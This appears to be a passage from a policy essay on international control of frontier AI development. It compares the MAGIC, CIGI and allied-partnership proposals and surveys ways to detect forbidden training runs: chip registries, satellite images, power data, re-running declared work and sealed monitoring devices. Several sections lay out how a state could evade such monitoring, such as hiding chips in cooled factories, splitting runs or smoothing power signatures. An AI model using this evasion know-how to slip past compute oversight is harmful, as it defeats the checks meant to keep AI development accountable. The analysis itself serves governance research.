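The permitted size would have to keep shrinking as models came to need fewer chips. Physics sets a lower limit on how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has found a comparable limit for AI. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in four years. For image recognition, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a halving every six months, or a sixteenfold fall in two years. The planners of 1946 knew about this kind of risk. Barnard and colleagues expected uranium enrichment to keep needing huge plants that used vast amounts of power, like those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but added that no law of nature required this. Engineers later developed centrifuge plants, which are smaller, use far less electricity and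 are much easier to hide.

Algorithms drive this decline, and the agency could not hold them. The 1946 plan left most research to countries and private bodies because it treated research on applying atomic discoveries as "non-dangerous", according to the text on Atomic Archive. Publishing a nuclear discovery could not turn ordinary material into uranium, but a paper on more efficient AI training can make a permitted cluster dangerous. An agency that wanted to keep its control would therefore have to restrict research, as the MIRI draft does, or keep lowering the limit and taking over more chips.

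Model weights are a problem mostly after training. If the agency trained the only dangerous model, it would start with the only copy and could guard it. But it could do nothing about weights that other developers had already published.

### Custody and monopoly

Under the control model, an agency has both physical custody of the dangerous materials and a monopoly on development, which means that nobody else may lawfully build the most dangerous systems. An agency could hold either power without the other.

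An agency could hold the dangerous materials without being the only one allowed to develop dangerous AI. It might own every large AI data centre and rent time to companies that meet its safety rules. The companies would still compete to build the best model, but the agency could cut off a dangerous training run at once, without going to court or using military force. Something similar exists for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to countries that lose their normal supply, while companies continue to enrich uranium.

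If the agency alone could lawfully develop dangerous AI but did not hold the chips, companies would keep theirs for running existing models and training small ones. This is cheaper than custody and leaves more property in private hands, but it gives up most of what the 1946 plan gained from ownership. A company with 100,000 chips could start a forbidden training run at any time, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for, as they would under the verification model.

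Custody of the materials therefore protects against cheating better than a monopoly on development does. The main argument for a monopoly is that it removes competition. If rival companies rent the agency's chips, each still has a reason to hurry and to spend less on safety. A sole developer can pause to think, provided nobody is secretly catching up.

### Three designs for AI

The proposal closest to a pure monopoly is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making a single secure facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a compute threshold, and they suggest setting it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Work on narrow systems,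 such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that do the same things but are provably safe. It would move on to more capable models slowly, and only after finding such designs. If it could not show that a design was safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The agency would take only partial custody of the dangerous materials, and only later. Member states would first order cloud companies to block large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would be easy because the companies already track how much computing their customers use. To make the ban last, members would also create a directory of chips and restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment.

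This looks much too weak on its own. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations could assemble enough chips for a leading model. But 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, could pass Hausenloy and colleagues' threshold in 12 days. A great many companies and all but the poorest governments could afford that. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the threshold to fall over time, which would bring still more owners under the ban. They say that they do not address whether the plan is politically feasible.

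*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower monopoly. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence that meets common standards. An international joint laboratory would be the only place to develop or run systems with higher but still tolerable risk. Nobody could build a system with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed.

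The laboratory could build a system above the licensing limit only if a separate agency recommended it and a political council authorised it, judging that the possible benefits to the world justified the risk. The laboratory might have almost nothing to do if AI turned out to be easy to control. If capabilities advanced much faster than safety, most frontier work would move into the laboratory, and even the laboratory would avoid training the most powerful models it could.

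This flexibility is attractive because governments could agree on the structure before they agree on how dangerous AI is. However, it brings back the problem that led Barnard and colleagues to give up on inspection. A company licensed to train systems just below the limit would have the chips, staff and methods to go just above it, so inspectors would have to watch for that step. Officials would also have to categorise each system before anyone had trained it, when its abilities are still uncertain. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have them rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. That is sensible, but it would push more systems into the laboratory and make companies fight harder over the boundary.

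Belfield's allied partnership would begin as a pilot project, without a monopoly. The United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands would fund it together with private companies, an arrangement modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for the next model. Later they would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and manufacturers would sell the best chips preferentially, or eventually exclusively, to the partnership.

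Cost is the main reason for companies to join such a scheme. Belfield projected in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, on a cluster that would use 5 gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Few companies could invest that much in one project. The partnership would give companies a share of the profits and governments a say in safety.

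| | MAGIC | CIGI joint laboratory | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may train the most dangerous models?** | The consortium | The laboratory, with the council's permission | Anyone the law allows at first; later mostly or only the partnership |
| **What may others train?** | Models below a compute threshold | Lower-risk models, under licence where necessary | Smaller models |
| **Who holds the chips?** | The consortium holds its own; members restrict the rest | The laboratory holds its own; licensed providers hold others | The partnership gets the newest chips first, and perhaps all of them |
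| **Who is in charge?** | Member states, open to all countries | An international council | The United States, after consulting its allies |

This alliance would not be a third party, and it would exclude China. Belfield considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage. The alliance could share some safety evidence with China. Belfield thinks it would also look less threatening than a purely American project, because it would be hard to secretly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. China might still see a monopoly run by its rival as a good reason to race.

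### Would a long lead keep rivals out?

Emery-Xu and colleagues add to the reason given in 1946 for expecting a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring. They argue that the agency's technical lead might discourage others from trying to compete. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, for example, they might get so far ahead that other great powers could not hope to catch up. A limit on compute, by contrast, holds many developers at about the same level, just short of the forbidden one, so a developer that cheats can quickly overtake the rest.

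Suppose a state would have to spend 10 units to try to catch up with the agency, and success would be worth 100. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than 10%. If the agency's lead were long enough to reduce that chance to 5%, it would deter the state even without inspections.

So far, leads in AI have been far too short for this. OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability whose weights anyone could download. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Releases since then have not widened the gap to years.

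Those figures come from a market in which many developers could buy chips, and a rival without chips would fall further behind. This is a fair defence of a monopoly, but the agency's lead would then come from its custody of the materials. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a different case in mind, in which AI helps to improve AI and the leader's advantage grows without custody. Their argument would be much stronger in that case, though a rival that expected it might also try harder to take the lead first.

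Even a long lead would deter only states that want to be first. If a system two years behind the agency's best would still be worth 30 units to a government that wants better cyberweapons, and the government can almost certainly build it for 10, it will do so however advanced the agency is. The cost of reaching a fixed level also keeps falling, so dozens of others could reach the level that first raised concern even while the agency stayed well ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this point for biological weapons. They write that if even modest AI helps people make such weapons, the world would also need some form of global verification.

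Relying on a lead also conflicts with MAGIC's purpose. If a consortium is one year ahead and stops for eighteen months to solve a safety problem, it loses its lead unless something else is holding its rivals back. A more cautious agency therefore has to depend more on custody of the chips.

A lead can also disappear through theft. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Hausenloy and colleagues offer it as proof that a huge organisation can keep a secret. The project did keep its secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. A thief who took an AI model's weights would have the finished product and would not need to build a copy.

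### Taking over what companies already own

In 1946 the American plants belonged to the government, which could have transferred them to the Authority by treaty. Today private companies own most of the AI chips, models and data centres, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Belfield estimates that buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars. Taking them without paying would meet fierce legal and political resistance. Even threatening to do so could cause a stock market crash, because technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American stock index.

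Buying new chips would be much easier than seizing old ones. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and the agency buys all the new chips from now on. After three years, the chips that others already owned would make up only an eighth of total capacity, and some of those would have worn out. The agency would control most of the world's AI computing capacity without seizing any chips.

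The agency would need an extraordinary budget. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in its 2025 financial year, more than two hundred times the IAEA's regular annual budget. The agency could recover much of the cost by renting out the chips, since most of them would be running ordinary services. It would then be the only supplier of chips that nearly every large business needs, which raises concerns about its power.

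An eighth of the world's chips could still be enough for a dangerous training run. The agency would have to stop owners from pooling their chips, perhaps by limiting the size of private clusters. Buying the new chips shrinks the problem each year but does not solve it in the first few years, which may matter most.

### Sites, staff and votes

Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral location for MAGIC and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small facility might fit there, but Singapore's electricity demand averages between 6 and 7 gigawatts, and the cluster that Belfield describes would need another 5. Belfield would put the partnership's clusters in the United States, which has the energy and the companies, but no rival would regard it as neutral.

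The 1946 answer to the risk of seizure was to spread the facilities across countries. With five equal sites in five countries, a government that seized the one on its territory would get only a fifth of the chips, but it would get the whole model if every site held a copy of the weights. The agency could keep the full weights at fewer sites, or encrypt them so that no one country held all the keys. Spreading a single training run across sites also slows it. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

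Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building the agency's data centre in a vulnerable place, so that any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons and would have less reason to fear what went on inside. They point out that the world's most advanced chip factories are already in such a place, Taiwan. A vulnerable site might reassure governments that could launch the attack, but smaller countries would get no such protection. It would also be awkward to combine with the tight physical security that Hausenloy and colleagues want.

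Recruiting would be easier for a monopoly in one respect, because it would be the only place to work on the most advanced AI. Barnard and colleagues expected an agency that did exciting research to attract much better people than one that only policed others. But researchers at MAGIC would work in separate compartments under close monitoring, could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not take a similar job afterwards. Belfield describes the small windowless rooms where people with access to American secrets often work, and expects such conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research.

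Governments usually protect secrets by hiring their own citizens and checking their foreign ties. As an international agency, MAGIC could not do that and still represent its members. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the moratorium while only a carefully chosen group works on the most sensitive research. This would help security, but a country with nobody in that group would have to trust what the others told it.

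Members also have to decide who can approve the next model. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Consensus could leave the agency unable to act, while a simple majority could approve a system that one of the great powers considered a threat. Weighted voting can give a member a veto even if the rules don't explicitly grant one. Major IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16%, can block them. Belfield thinks the United States would find all three options hard to accept and expects it to make the final decisions in the allied partnership, though its allies could object or leave.

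An international agency might work better if approving a more powerful model required the consent of nearly all members, while a few members could pause a training run. If members deadlocked, the world would keep the AI it already had. That would suit people who fear the next model more than they want it, but members that had paid billions for the agency would not tolerate a deadlock forever.

### Sharing the benefits without sharing the danger

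Countries that give up their own frontier AI will expect something in return. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the consortium first share scientific results, such as new medicines, because one country can use a discovery without leaving less for the others. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the income from them. The proposal has no formula for dividing that income, and negotiating one would probably take years.

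Sharing the AI itself is riskier. Barnard and colleagues faced the same problem with reactor fuel and hoped to solve it by "denaturing" uranium and plutonium, treating them so that nobody could make a bomb from them. A later statement on Atomic Archive corrected public misunderstanding of how much safety this offered, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible.

AI safeguards have the same weakness, since anyone with a model's weights can often remove them. The agency would do better to keep the weights and let members use the model over the internet, an option Belfield considers. Members would then depend on a service that the agency could cut off. They could also use the model's answers to train their own models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A more useful service would also give a rival more help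 in catching up.

Members would also worry about who hands over their chips first, which is close to the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Suppose a state would gain 3 units if everyone gave up their chips, but lose 10 if it gave up all of its own and its rival then backed out. If it thinks there is a 30% chance the rival will back out, the expected value of handing everything over at once is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so it refuses. If both sides instead hand over a tenth at a time and the rival backs out after the first step, the state loses only 1. The expected value is then 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, so it agrees.

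Barnard and colleagues also planned to transfer control in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with the bombs. Small steps protect a state from a rival that openly backs out early, but much less from one that hands over every chip it has declared and hides another 100,000.

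## Can an outside agency detect forbidden AI development?

A state would find it difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but nobody can yet rule it out, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's review of the detection methods in eight proposals for AI agreements (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Any agency that does more than publish standards has to monitor known chips, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to spot and a cheater needs fewer chips every year.

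### How long a forbidden run takes

The agency's deadline comes from a short calculation:

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed used)

Suppose a state has 1,000 hidden chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the training program keeps them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (The 12 days given earlier for 1,000 H100s assumes less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and 50% use.)

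With ten times the chips, the run takes 2.9 days. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for the same ability, 1,000 chips can finish the run in about two weeks, or 500 chips in 29 days. The run would also use only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would be legal until the agency lowered its limit.

This is the breakout time for AI. The agency has to detect the training run and get someone to respond before it ends. In practice, a developer also has to collect data and usually makes false starts, which adds time. A state that starts with a strong published model and only trains it further could need much less time.

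The biggest uncertainty is how fast algorithms will improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With today's algorithms, 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years of progress at the slow rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 107 days. At the fast rate, one year of progress would cut the time to 48 days.

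### Counting chips from the factory onwards

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rely mainly on tracking chips, because they doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors would record each chip's identity at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Owners would report every later sale or move. As in plutonium accounting, the number of chips a factory has made should equal the number in registered sites, in transit or in the scrap bin. A factory could cheat by reporting good chips as defective, so inspectors would have to monitor the scrap too.

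This works much less well for chips already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million chips with no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments that can demand sales records should do better. But even if they lost track of only 1% of the total, about 200,000 chips would be missing.

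Smuggling adds to the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, the shipments would amount to roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days.

Chips could also help report their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. However, anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another machine answer from the approved location. If a chip stops answering, the agency knows that something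 is wrong but not where the chip went.

### Looking for hidden sites

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so large sites need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the breakout calculation.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Approximate power | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
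|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings with only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Detection gets much worse for smaller sites. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they don't publish their results.

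Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres, unlike offices, draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do bitcoin mines and some factories, and an American government survey found 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The records' accuracy also depends on the power company's honesty, which is a problem if its government is the suspect.

To hide a site, a state could, for example, put the chips inside a factory that already has heavy cooling, or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more than that. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if states deliberately conceal them.

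The state could also spread the work over many small sites. If a treaty left clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, 63 of them would hold just over 1,000 chips. Even if they lost half their efficiency by working over the internet, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so this kind of training may be hard to detect from internet traffic. It is still unclear whether this method can produce a frontier model.

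### What inspectors can learn inside a known data centre

Inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks, and put cameras and guards at the doors. These measures show that the declared chips are still there but not what they are computing, because a rack training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

To detect forbidden AI development, the agency needs records of chip use. The operator logs each job, the chips it ran on and the time it took, and the agency checks whether the verified jobs account for all the available chip time. If the agency cannot account for 3% of the time at a site with 10,000 chips, the missing time is equivalent to 300 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a month. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 3% would allow 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times a limit of 10²⁴. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants, where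 a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a large quantity of material.

Accurate records can also be misleading. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations with the repeats included. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations would have 5 × 10²⁴ operations to use for something else.

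Inspectors can check the records by re-running part of the work. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors pick random stretches between copies, repeat them on a trusted computer and check whether the result matches the next copy. If 1% of the stretches are false and re-running a false stretch always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. An operator might invent false records that still pass, or split one large run into many small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a model from 2022, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could counter splitting by requiring every declared run to start from random weights that they can reproduce.

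Sensors offer a less intrusive check. Thousands of chips in a training run tend to start and stop together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, this made the data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts at a time. Programs that look for such patterns have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool them. An operator could smooth out the pattern with only a slight loss of speed.

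Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but a large training run would have to send far more data between groups. Better methods of training across separate sites would weaken this limit. The last resort, as in the MIRI draft, is to switch off the chips, which costs the operator all the income from them.

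### People who know about the project

A hidden data centre needs builders, engineers and researchers, and any of them might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The asylum proposed in the MIRI draft would have to cover whole families, because few people will inform on a government that holds their relatives.

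Inspectors could also interview researchers. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is probably in the tens of thousands, so other researchers might notice if a few hundred of the best dropped out of sight. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

Human sources matter most if the agency also restricts research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But some ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so a serious research programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

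These methods are the hardest to quantify. A government can choose loyal staff, keep the group small and coach its members for interviews. It will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could build AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, but expect this to become much harder as the systems become more capable.

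### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to design and implement. They rated feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. They assumed that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the numbers. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware methods on a scale from deployable now to speculative.

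| Method | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| **Satellite images** | High, under 1 year | Deployable now for coarse detection, with power data |
| **Physical inspection** | Feasible now, given access | Deployable now |
| **Location checks by timed signals** | High, 2–4 years | Near-term |
| **Slow connections between groups of chips** | High, 1–2 years | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
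| **Re-running declared work** | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
| **Sealed monitoring devices on chips** | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |
| **Spies, interviews and whistleblowers** | High, under 1 year | Not rated |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature. One estimate in that survey is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop counters that record a chip's operations securely, and another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. The years in Scher and Thiergart's column start when somebody commits to the work, so the methods are not necessarily two years closer than when they made their estimates two years ago.

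Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, though cheats could probably get around the first three layers until engineers make much more progress.

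Several layers of detection can work well together even if each is mediocre. If six independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six missed it would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But a hidden site full of older chips would contain none of the agency's devices, leaving only the three layers that depend on people. The chance of missing the violation would then rise to 0.6³, or about 22%.

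### Chips compared with uranium

Many of these methods come from nuclear safeguards. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive too. They show where an AI agency would need methods the IAEA never had.

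Monitoring advanced chips is most like monitoring uranium at the production stage, because both pass through a few large plants where inspectors can count the output. Chips also go out of date, unlike stolen plutonium, which remains dangerous for millennia.

Chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Diverted plutonium is missing from the store, but a chip can work on a forbidden model overnight and be back to answering customers' questions in the morning, so the agency has to track how each chip is used as well as where it is. Inspectors can swab a wall for traces of uranium, whereas computation leaves no such residue. A stock of weapons-grade uranium is also suspicious in itself, while a large cluster of chips may have an ordinary use, such as designing medicines or running a bank's systems.

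The comparison with nuclear inspection fails once a model has been trained. An inspector can watch workers dismantle a warhead, but Barnett notes that a state could hardly prove it had deleted every copy of a model's weights, since those of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. An agency that misses the training run would have to look for clusters of a few chips, which are far too small for satellites to detect. This is the strongest reason to concentrate on stopping the training run.

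### Is training compute still the right thing to count?

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that a model gets its dangerous abilities in one large run. This was roughly true of GPT-4 but is less true of newer systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier abilities without crossing a training threshold: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model after its first training, and giving a model more computing time per question. The last requires no extra training, and none of the existing thresholds the paper surveys imposes duties on a developer that only runs a model.

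Running many copies at once adds to the problem. A company that ran AI agents on 10,000 chips for a year, at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, would use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, none of which would count towards a training limit. If the agents were doing AI research, they could find better training methods, and the limit would then be too high.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that covers both, *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(running compute), where *a* and *b* are weights. With equal weights, a system with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the running compute would get the same score. The idea is sensible, but nobody knows the right weights, and they probably differ between writing computer viruses and designing biological viruses. A developer also can't know in advance how much running compute its users will need.

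Training compute is still worth counting because it gives early warning, but it can't be the only measure. An agency that tracks chips and all their operations can use the same seals, records and inspectors to apply a training limit today and a limit on running agents later. It would still need to test what each model can do.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the inspections that would reassure a rival could also help it win a war. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a state will refuse to show them so much that an enemy could use the information against it. An agreement is possible only when the least access that catches cheating is no more than the state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman argue that catching cheating has usually required more access than that, and that this ruined arms control between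 the world wars, during much of the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

In Iraq, for example, the security services that protected Saddam Hussein also hid evidence of the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Even a government with no weapons programme to hide could have feared that inspectors might help someone kill its leader.

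Forbidden AI development looks hard to detect. The same cluster may be used to run hospital services and to choose military targets, and inspectors can't check that it is not training a forbidden model without learning something about its other work. Barnett expects that states may refuse to open military data centres at all, which would make it hard for even a compliant state to prove its compliance.

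One compromise is to count the chips at military sites but let the work done there stay secret. The agency would assume that all of those chips were being used for forbidden development. A site with 2,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁶. Rivals might therefore tolerate a small allowance of chips if they think the danger starts at 10²⁶. The allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improved.

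### Proving compliance without showing the work

Engineers hope to lower *c* at declared sites by letting operators prove what their chips did while keeping their code and data secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device turns all traffic into timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change if even one bit of the data changes and from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that its declared work produces the same codes. Traffic that no declared job explains would be a sign of cheating. The method still needs guards to stop someone from carrying out a disk, and it doesn't cover data centres that the agency doesn't know exist.

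Some chips can also produce the proof themselves. They have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting even the chip's owner look inside, then signs a report of what it ran. Nvidia's H100 has one, but it covers only a single chip, and frontier training uses thousands. Ansari also recalls that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's older version. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares sealed areas, which are fast but require trust in the company that made them, with two alternatives. Re-running work takes little extra computing but gives only statistical assurance, while mathematical proofs require no trust in hardware but take a great deal of it. China would be reluctant to trust a sealed area designed by Nvidia, and so would the United States if Huawei had designed it.

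A sealed monitoring device around the chip may be the most promising option. A second, simpler processor would check everything that goes in and out, and would disable the chip if someone broke the seal. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could fit one version to existing chips. Both rivals would have to examine the design, take random samples apart and check that the other had not hidden a back door.

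The device would not have to be unbreakable. A state's laboratory could probably defeat the seal on one chip, but Ansari points out that it could hardly do this to thousands one by one without leaving evidence. A flaw planted at the factory would be more serious, since it would affect every chip.

If these devices work, they should make inspection of declared civilian sites acceptable to many governments. They help much less with finding hidden sites, where inspectors need to enter buildings that a state says have nothing to do with AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such visits at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

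### Which agencies this could support

The standards model needs no international detection, because each government checks its own companies.

A verification agency could do useful work with existing methods. Registries, visits and cameras could show whether companies at declared sites follow the rules, and satellites would probably find most large sites that nobody had tried hard to hide. Suppose a state starts a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 10,000 hidden chips, which would take 289 days. If the agency finds the site after four months, other governments have more than five months to respond. But if the danger starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of that size on the same chips would take about three days, and governments could only punish the state afterward. The threat of punishment might still deter the state, but that depends on the chance of detection, which nobody has measured.

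An enforcement agency needs faster and more precise information than a verification agency, because it must know which chips to stop while the run is still going. At declared sites, resident inspectors could provide this information today, and sealed devices could later do so less intrusively. At hidden sites, an enforcement agency would know no more than a verification agency and would need stronger evidence before anyone used force, so its extra powers help mainly where chips are already monitored.

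A control agency would have the easiest job at known sites, since it would run the large clusters itself and any other large cluster would be a violation. Tracking new chips is also the most reliable part of detection. But a single hidden rival can break a monopoly, so the agency would depend heavily on the accuracy of its initial count of the world's existing chips. If it missed 10,000 chips and algorithms improved threefold a year, after three years those chips could do what takes 270,000 today, provided they still worked.

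## Would the leading powers accept it?

Counting the world's chips would require the United States and China to open their data centres and sales records to outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues have reason to doubt that either country would agree. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. If this pattern holds for AI, the two countries that matter most will refuse anything stronger than the standards model.

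Biological weapons illustrate the thesis. Major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Those powers already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". A germ weapon could also infect the side that used it. The major powers therefore gave up little, and the ban kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer states. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

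Emery-Xu and colleagues explain two other treaties in much the same way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither superpower saw much military use for them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States left it in 2002, when such defences had begun to look viable. Smaller states have given up far more, but they could often rely on a major power to protect them, which the United States and China cannot do.

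### Limits that great powers did accept

Great powers have nevertheless accepted some serious limits on their own forces.

| Agreement | What great powers limited | What they kept | Who checked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty (1922)** | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers, submarines and land-based aircraft | Nobody | Lapsed in 1936, after Japan withdrew |
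| **Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Each side, from a distance | In force |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and those launched from ships and aircraft | American and Soviet inspectors | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
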